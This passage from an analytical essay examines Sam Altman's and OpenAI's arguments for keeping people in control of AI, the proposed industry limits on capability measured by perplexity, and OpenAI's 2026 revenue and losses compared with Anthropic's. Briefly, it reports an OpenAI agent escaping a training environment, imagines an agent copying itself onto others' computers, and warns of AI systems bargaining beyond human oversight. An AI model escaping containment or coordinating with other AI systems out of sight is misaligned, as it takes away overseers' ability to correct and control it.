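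Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about the law and liability, but criticises him because Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence, which encourages everyone else to race. Anthropic's requests for restraint are less convincing because it is in the lead.

### What Altman offers instead

Altman wants almost everyone to have powerful AI. In the June plan, he and Pachocki promised "a personal AGI" for every person on Earth. He told Senra that OpenAI should offer one interface for individuals and one service that anyone can build on, and should leave most products to others rather than compete with all its customers or try to take over the economy. He said he hoped 100 million new businesses and 8 billion people would use what OpenAI provides.

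He also wants to release AI in stages and correct mistakes as they appear, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The approach dates from 2019, when the company was too nervous to publish GPT-2 all at once and released it in stages, though the model now looks harmless. OpenAI corrected a mistake this way in April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, a problem that laboratory tests had not caught in time. Users complained, and the company began withdrawing the update within about three days.

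The method depends on mistakes being small enough to survive and visible enough to notice, as flattery was. An agent that copied itself onto thousands of other people's computers might be neither small nor visible, and OpenAI could not withdraw it by switching off its own servers. Altman admitted to Senra that the work would get harder because models were about to match the smartest people, but he insisted that nobody could solve the problem by cutting off contact with reality. He agreed with the "doomers" that AI developers should err on the side of safety, and disagreed only with their belief that the problem has no solution.

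### Users, voters or governments?

"People" could mean the users of AI, the voters who live with its effects or the governments that act for them, and more power for one of these groups can mean less for another. Suppose a landlord wants an AI agent to screen tenants by reading everything they have ever posted online. If users are in control, the agent does it. But voters might want to forbid it, and a government might want a copy of the results.

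The clearest ranking Altman has signed is from 2023, when he and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the public should democratically set the outer limits for the most powerful systems and that users should have "a lot of control" within those limits, according to The Decoder. He repeated in *Our principles* that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone. Under this arrangement, the landlord could do as he liked with whatever voters allowed, but they could ban his search.

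The arrangement is sensible, but nobody has built the democratic part. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to decide how AI should behave, and said in advance that the results would not bind it. There is also no global parliament, so if Congress set the limits, a nurse in Indonesia who uses ChatGPT every day would have no vote on what it may become.

Using AI is also different from controlling its future. Each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users can decide what to ask and can stop using its products, but none of them can decide whether OpenAI trains its next model. When Altman talks about empowerment, he usually means the control people have as users, which his company sells.

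### Is OpenAI part of the problem?

A company that supplied 8 billion people and 100 million businesses would be one of the greatest concentrations of power in history. It could raise prices, change the rules or cut someone off, so it would have power over its customers even if it never competed with them. Apple makes very few of the apps in its App Store, yet it has long taken up to 30% of what many developers earn there. Altman's promise not to swallow the economy may be sincere, but he could change his mind. Ball uses James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written promises that nothing enforces.

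OpenAI's history is not reassuring on this point, because the formal check on Altman failed. In June 2023 he told a Bloomberg conference that it was important that the board could fire him. The board fired him that November, but he was back within five days because nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. Three of the four directors who had removed him soon left the board.

His employees had turned out to be the real check, though that time they used their power to bring him back. Ball describes this kind of dependence on other people's cooperation. It may not last, because if OpenAI succeeds in building an automated researcher by 2028, a threat by its human researchers to quit will matter much less, whether they support him or oppose him.

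The best reply to this objection is that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, as Altman and Brockman argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. This argument has some merit, because a business can often switch to another company's model in days, and capable Chinese models are free to download. But competition also makes laboratories hurry, which raises the risk of losing control. Altman and Brockman acknowledge this when they ask for shared rules so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind.

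### Did anyone agree to this?

In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent while talking about respect for democracy. Altman partly conceded the point when Collison asked whether it was a mistake to train models in hacking. He acknowledged that the models are very good at it, "But, who asked for this? Why are you doing this?" He thought his field had not explained well enough why the benefits were worth the dangers.

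His defenders can answer that the public never voted for electricity or the internet either, and that more than a billion people have chosen to use ChatGPT. But using ChatGPT to plan a holiday doesn't mean agreeing to superintelligence. When the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building it, polled 2,000 American adults in 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. A campaign group's poll deserves some caution, but no poll has shown that a majority wants the companies to hurry. A sufficiently widespread disaster would also affect people who had never used AI.

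O'Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, doubts that even users choose freely. He was answering a post on X in which Altman opposed a future where people only do tasks that AI systems decide to reward. O'Shei, who teaches app development, thinks that future has arrived, because a programmer who refuses to use AI will fall behind colleagues and lose the job. He probably exaggerates. In August 2026 only about a third of American employees used AI at work even a few times a week, so most were evidently keeping their jobs without it. Managers also still decide what to reward, and they could decide differently. But he is right that one person's freedom to refuse is of little use when competitors don't refuse, and the same is true of AI companies.

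The New World made a more personal objection. Altman had promoted cures himself in a September 2025 blog post called "Abundant Intelligence", where he wrote, "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. The Independent's *ChatGPT boss predicts when AI could cure cancer* made this sound like a dated forecast, but he gave no date and said "maybe".

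In Altman's defence, he can promise a cure for cancer and still object to people who want obedience in return. In August he was mocking that exchange, and his blog post had not asked anyone to give anything up. The rest of the post is more awkward for him. He wrote that the same 10 gigawatts might instead provide a tutor for every student on Earth, and that with too little computing power "we'll have to choose". He wanted to build enough to avoid the choice. Until someone does, OpenAI makes that choice without a vote from cancer patients or students.

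### Against a single superintelligence

Collison called his episode "Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence". One system far more capable than everything else would raise both of Altman's fears. If it obeyed its owner, the owner would have no rival, and if it stopped obeying, nobody could restrain it. Even a system that governed wisely would leave people out of the decisions, so making it safe would not satisfy Altman. He told Senra that people should not let their distrust of one another lead them to hand control to a model.

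Having several superintelligences would help with this if they were separate, since a thousand copies of one model would share its faults. Rival systems could check one another's work, as Ball's balance of power requires. But they could also bargain with one another in ways that people could not follow, which would leave people able to choose between AI systems but not to control any of them.

Altman spent much of November warning about this last problem. Early in the month, he said people shouldn't surrender decisions to advanced systems, as Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026) reports. On 18 November, he told the *New York Times* that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea" and could happen by accident or design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

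### The proposal to limit AI

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit.

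*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the main reason given for these limits, which is that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". For example, a city council might have an AI that writes a budget of ten million lines. The AI is honest and does exactly what the council asked, but no councillor can tell a good budget from a bad one. The council can still reject the budget, but it can't tell when it should, so it approves the budget every year.

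This goes well beyond what Altman told Senra. In August he talked mainly about who should have AI, a question on which safety from misuse and safety from domination conflict. A limit on capability can reduce both dangers, because a weaker system is easier to supervise and gives its owner less of an advantage. But people would wait longer for whatever a stronger system could have discovered. Someone would also have to enforce the limit everywhere, and an enforcer with that much authority would be another concentration of power.

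OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki had proposed this measure a week earlier. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and better models score lower. Suppose a model gave the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 before seeing each one. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, here ln 4 or about 1.39, and call it the loss.

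Prediction is a better test of intelligence than it sounds, because predicting the last page of a detective story requires working out who did it. But it is a strange way to measure AI "relative to people". Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were already worse at predicting the next word than a small version of GPT-3, which was not superintelligent. A perplexity score can therefore show that one model is stronger than another, but not whether people can still understand what a model does. OpenAI partly allows for this by saying the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

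Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called Pachocki's article valuable and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He agreed that there must be no recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game a limit based on it, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

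Companies measure loss after the first stage of training, when a model has only learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. A company that had reached the limit could therefore stop improving the first stage, use all its chips for the second and produce a much more capable model with the same measured loss. Pachocki had suggested using loss together with other measurements, so his idea survives Kaplan's criticism, but it would have to rely heavily on those other measurements.

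In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out larger gaps in the proposal: Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen to one that didn't. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh in one respect, since a limit that rises only when a company proves something still holds until the company proves it. But Downes is right if each company judges its own proof.

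OpenAI can point out that it has already paused training voluntarily. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused some training in the summer. OpenAI says it paused again in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. A company that loses ground by pausing alone has good reason to want its rivals bound too.

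Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. So far the discussion has been between OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei's embedded evaluators would at least let somebody outside the companies check whether a limit was being followed, and his proposed law would let a government enforce it. Without such measures, a few executives would set the limit for everyone else and ask to be trusted, which Altman had mocked in August.

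## What was OpenAI's business position, and did it shape what he said?

When the Senra episode came out, OpenAI was preparing to go public. Five days earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Anthropic's quarterly sales had passed OpenAI's for the first time. Admitting that customers change slowly could hurt a company in that position or give it a useful excuse. Altman probably believed what he said, because he had said much the same before OpenAI was preparing to go public. But OpenAI's situation may explain why he sounded so pleased about the delay.

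### The week of the interview

On 8 June OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed listing documents with the American securities regulator. A confidential filing lets the regulator examine a company's accounts before investors and rivals can read them. OpenAI had not chosen a date, but said the filing gave it "the option to go public sooner", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026).

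OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff on 19 August that the company "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast. She called the listing "another fundraise", according to CNBC reporting relayed in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI could afford to wait because it had raised $122 billion in March. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?* reports that Altman had wanted to list in the last quarter of 2026, while Friar wanted 2027.

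Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. That was about 32 times its annual revenue at the pace of April to June, when it took in $6.7 billion, and it makes sense only if they expected sales to grow enormously. But second-quarter revenue was only 18% higher than in the first quarter, which disappointed some shareholders, according to 赵 in *二季度收入仅增18%！OpenAI“暴雷”，远低于Anthropic*. *67亿美元 vs 115亿美元！OpenAI被Anthropic反超* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界 (Jinrongjie), reports that the operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, so OpenAI lost about $1.84 for every dollar of sales.

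Friar also told the staff that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% since the end of June, and that the part from business customers had risen 50%. The total had recently passed $40 billion. This is consistent with the spring quarter's revenue of $6.7 billion, or $26.8 billion over a year. A 35% rise to $40 billion implies that annualised revenue was about $30 billion at the end of June, slightly above the spring average. OpenAI's sales were speeding up when Altman said that everyone had been too ambitious.

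In autumn 2025 an interviewer asked Altman how OpenAI could commit to spending $1.4 trillion on computing when its revenue was reportedly $13 billion a year. "We're doing well more revenue than that," he replied, according to Fortune (2025). Business Chief's *Why are OpenAI's Executives Divided on its IPO?* reports a later plan to spend $600 billion over five years, and a prediction that OpenAI would burn through more than $200 billion before it generated any cash. The $600 billion averages $120 billion a year, about four and a half times OpenAI's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace. If customers took a decade to reorganise around AI, OpenAI would have to pay for many of its chips long before that reorganisation was complete.

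Several senior executives had also just left. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's product business, stepped down in July to recover from a long illness. In August Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, announced that he was leaving after eight years. Two days later the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, left after only eight months. 凤凰网's *OpenAI计划2027年或更早上市* (2026) reports that the changes worried some of OpenAI's backers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that such turnover was not especially unusual and that people watched OpenAI more closely than other companies. Investors have more reason to worry about Dresser's quick exit just before a listing than about Simo's, since Simo's illness is unrelated to how the business is doing.

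### How far behind Anthropic was it?

Anthropic told investors that its second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion, over fourteen times as much as a year earlier. 杨 also reports, in *Anthropic Q2营收飙升至逾115亿美元，同比涨超14倍*, that its adjusted operating profit was positive. In the table comparing Anthropic and OpenAI, the third-quarter revenue figures come from Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, and OpenAI's loss for that quarter comes from Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

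| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI's revenue | OpenAI's operating loss | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $4.73 billion |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $12.3 billion | Over $11.5 billion |
| Third | $10 billion | $13.5 billion | $16.96 billion |

The revenue columns are not quite comparable, because both companies sell some of their AI through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft and can record those sales differently. Suppose a customer pays a provider $100 for AI and the provider keeps $30. Anthropic can record $100 of revenue and $30 of expenses, while on certain partner sales OpenAI would record only $70 of revenue. Both companies end up with $70, but Anthropic's revenue looks larger. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that both methods follow American accounting rules. The choice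 depends partly on which company controls the relationship with the customer.

The same problem affects annualised revenue, and multiplying a month's sales by twelve makes the gap look larger in dollars. 杨 reports in *Anthropic 7月年化营收据称超650亿美元，较去年年底增超7倍* that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. OpenAI's figure of just over $40 billion leaves out money that Anthropic would have counted.

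OpenAI later estimated its annualised revenue by Anthropic's method and got about $70 billion instead of $50 billion, or 40% more. If the same proportion applied in the spring, its second-quarter revenue would have been about $9.4 billion, still well below Anthropic's $11.5 billion. Anthropic's lead was therefore probably real, but only about half as large as it looked.

OpenAI's losses can also be measured in two ways. The adjusted operating loss was $10.1 billion in the second quarter and $10.9 billion in the third. It excludes pay in company shares, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Adding that back gives the $13.5 billion in the table. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, but it reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company. Anthropic's results change even more with the measure. In the third quarter it had an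 adjusted operating margin of 15%, or a profit of about $2.5 billion, but an ordinary operating loss of $567 million.

### Sora and Atlas

Altman blamed OpenAI's difficult year partly on a lack of focus. In July he told Patrick O'Shaughnessy on *Invest Like the Best* that the company had taken on too many projects, most of them good, according to the edited transcript in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman谈Kimi、蒸馏和机器人* (2026).

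The best-known project OpenAI gave up was Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos. Podcast Alpha reports that Altman said the business "would have been super successful", but that OpenAI wanted the computing power for coding. Reports differ on when Sora ended because OpenAI closed it in stages. It announced the decision on 24 March 2026 and shut the app and website on 26 April. Developers who had built Sora's video models into their own products had until 24 September, so some businesses could still use the models at the time of the Senra interview.

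OpenAI also discontinued Atlas, the web browser it had launched in October 2025, as a separate product. By August it was promoting a "super-app" that combined Codex, ChatGPT and a browser. A browser runs mostly on its user's own computer, so dropping Atlas would have mainly freed engineers' time rather than chips.

The closure of Sora counts against the idea that slow customers were holding OpenAI back. A company with too few buyers would have spare chips, but OpenAI closed a product it expected to succeed because it had a better use for the chips. On 30 April, Friar responded to concerns about missed targets by saying that she saw "a vertical wall of demand" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026)). But she would not claim that OpenAI had "hit on absolutely everything", and growth that quarter turned out to be 18%. A lack of chips may have caused some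 of the shortfall, but much of it probably came from competition with Anthropic, whose programming tool, Claude Code, had become a great success.

### Can sales be too fast and change too slow?

In the July interview, Altman also said that the AI industry's revenue had grown more steeply than anyone expected. Less than four weeks later, he told Senra that everyone had expected too much too soon. That remark also contrasts with a January blog post, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, in which Friar (2026) wrote that ChatGPT had led to "broad adoption and deep usage on a scale that no one predicted".

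Altman's two statements can both be true, because a firm can start paying for AI and still keep its old software. In July he was comparing AI sales with what OpenAI had feared in early 2025, and in August he was comparing the upheaval among software companies with what he had expected in 2023.

OpenAI and Anthropic could grow very quickly while most software spending continued to go where it had before. In the summer their combined annualised revenue was about $105 billion, while the research firm Gartner had forecast that the world would spend about $1.4 trillion on software in 2026. Their revenue also came disproportionately from heavy users, especially programmers, and the typical company spent very little on AI.

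Friar's examples were students stuck on homework, parents planning trips and people preparing for doctors' appointments, none of whom needed a purchasing department's approval. Her claim about individuals is compatible with Altman's about companies, although "no one predicted" and "we've all been too ambitious" sound odd coming from the same business.

Most of the surprising "industry" growth that Altman described in July was going to his main competitor, Anthropic, even allowing for the two companies' different accounting. Between the first and second quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by about $6.8 billion and OpenAI's by $1 billion.

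### Did he have a motive?

Altman had good reasons to keep quiet about slow adoption. OpenAI's valuation depended on customers buying far more AI within a few years, and he was reportedly the executive who most wanted an early listing. According to 金融界's commentary *Anthropic，撑起AI下半场* (2026), Friar told staff at an all-hands meeting in July that a single month had added more annualised revenue than the whole second quarter. If OpenAI had an agreed message that summer, it was that growth was picking up, and Altman's remark didn't support it.

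Altman could also gain from the remark. Saying that the whole field was too optimistic makes OpenAI's own missed targets look normal. The company had missed its target for ChatGPT users, and its second quarter had disappointed investors. Shareholders who believe that customers are just slow and will buy later have a reason to keep their shares. A slow transition is also less frightening to people who fear for their jobs, and Altman complained in the same interview that the field had made AI sound scary.

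Inertia would have been a poor excuse for OpenAI's second quarter, though. Anthropic was selling similar products to similar companies and had more than doubled its revenue in three months. Any investor who had read the *Journal* that week knew that business customers were willing to spend heavily on AI, and that OpenAI had got less of the money. Altman did not offer that excuse. He was explaining why he disagreed with Tobi Lütke about 2026, and he spoke about software companies and their customers without mentioning OpenAI's sales.

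American securities law gave him another reason for restraint. A company that has filed to list is not supposed to promote its shares through the press. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders just before the company listed, and Google added the text to its official documents. A modest remark about slow customers carries less legal risk than a forecast of soaring sales. But Altman also predicted the greatest boom in small-business creation in history, so he can't have chosen every sentence with the law in mind.

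The best evidence that he meant it is that he had already described companies as stuck in their ways at Sequoia's conference in May 2025, thirteen months before OpenAI filed to list. His use of his own inbox as an example also suggests that he was thinking aloud rather than delivering a prepared line. Unlike in 2025, however, he now welcomed the inertia. By 2026 OpenAI faced protests against data centres and a public that was mostly worried about AI, so it had much more to gain from promising a gentle transition.

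That evidence is only circumstantial, and Altman has not explained the change himself. But he had watched OpenAI's agents break out of a test that summer, and the company was still slowing down Astra when the episode appeared. Those events could have made him sincerely glad that the economy was not reorganising overnight.

### The autumn

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost 50% more than in the second quarter and nearly three times the level of a year before. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report, credits new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents. Brockman said that revenue from business customers had doubled during the quarter and now made up more than half of the total. Many companies could evidently change their spending on AI within three months. OpenAI's adjusted loss grew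 in absolute terms but fell from about $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue.

On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion, but on 8 October she corrected the figure to $50 billion. The higher figure came from information OpenAI had given investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic, so it counted partners' sales in full. OpenAI's business had not changed between the two reports, but AI shares dropped after the correction, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). With investors this nervous about OpenAI's growth, it is hard to believe that Altman talked about slow adoption to impress them.

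Then growth seems to have stopped. At the end of November annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before and about 20% less than OpenAI had expected internally. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays the *Journal*'s explanation that the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model was at least partly to blame. Google and Amazon had also released models that users liked. Landymore reports that, according to insiders, existing customers had not increased their spending.

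OpenAI's quarterly revenue can still rise while its annualised figure is flat. At $50 billion a year, it would take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, a quarter more than in the third. That would bring its 2026 revenue to about $35 billion, compared with about $13 billion in 2025 and a reported internal target of $30 billion. The annualised figure is also partly an estimate. According to Landymore, OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products, based on recent use. Because OpenAI had cut its prices, customers could be using more AI without paying more.

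The stall doesn't fit Altman's theory very well. A model that some programmers disliked was apparently enough to hold back OpenAI's sales within weeks, because they could buy a competitor's. If inertia were the main force in this market, OpenAI's customers would have kept buying whatever it sold them, as he said software customers do.

The company's official response nevertheless somewhat resembled what Altman said in August. OpenAI told Forlini that the world had barely begun to realize AI's potential economic benefits, and added that the company was growing rapidly and that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly". This is the clearest sign that slow adoption can be a convenient explanation for OpenAI. But the response came more than three months after the interview, so it is little evidence of why Altman raised the idea.

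OpenAI still had time to recover. It expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, but a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate. Raising more money was getting harder. In November it was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but by early December it was struggling to complete a $20 billion round even after lowering both the valuation and the amount. Anthropic had gone public in November, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

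*OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" OpenAI's main goal in a memo that became public on 4 December. Under this measure, money counts for less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $100 million from an insurer that signs now counts in full, while the same contract signed three years from now counts as about $75 million. Altman may be glad that companies are taking their time, but each year they wait reduces their value to OpenAI by this measure.
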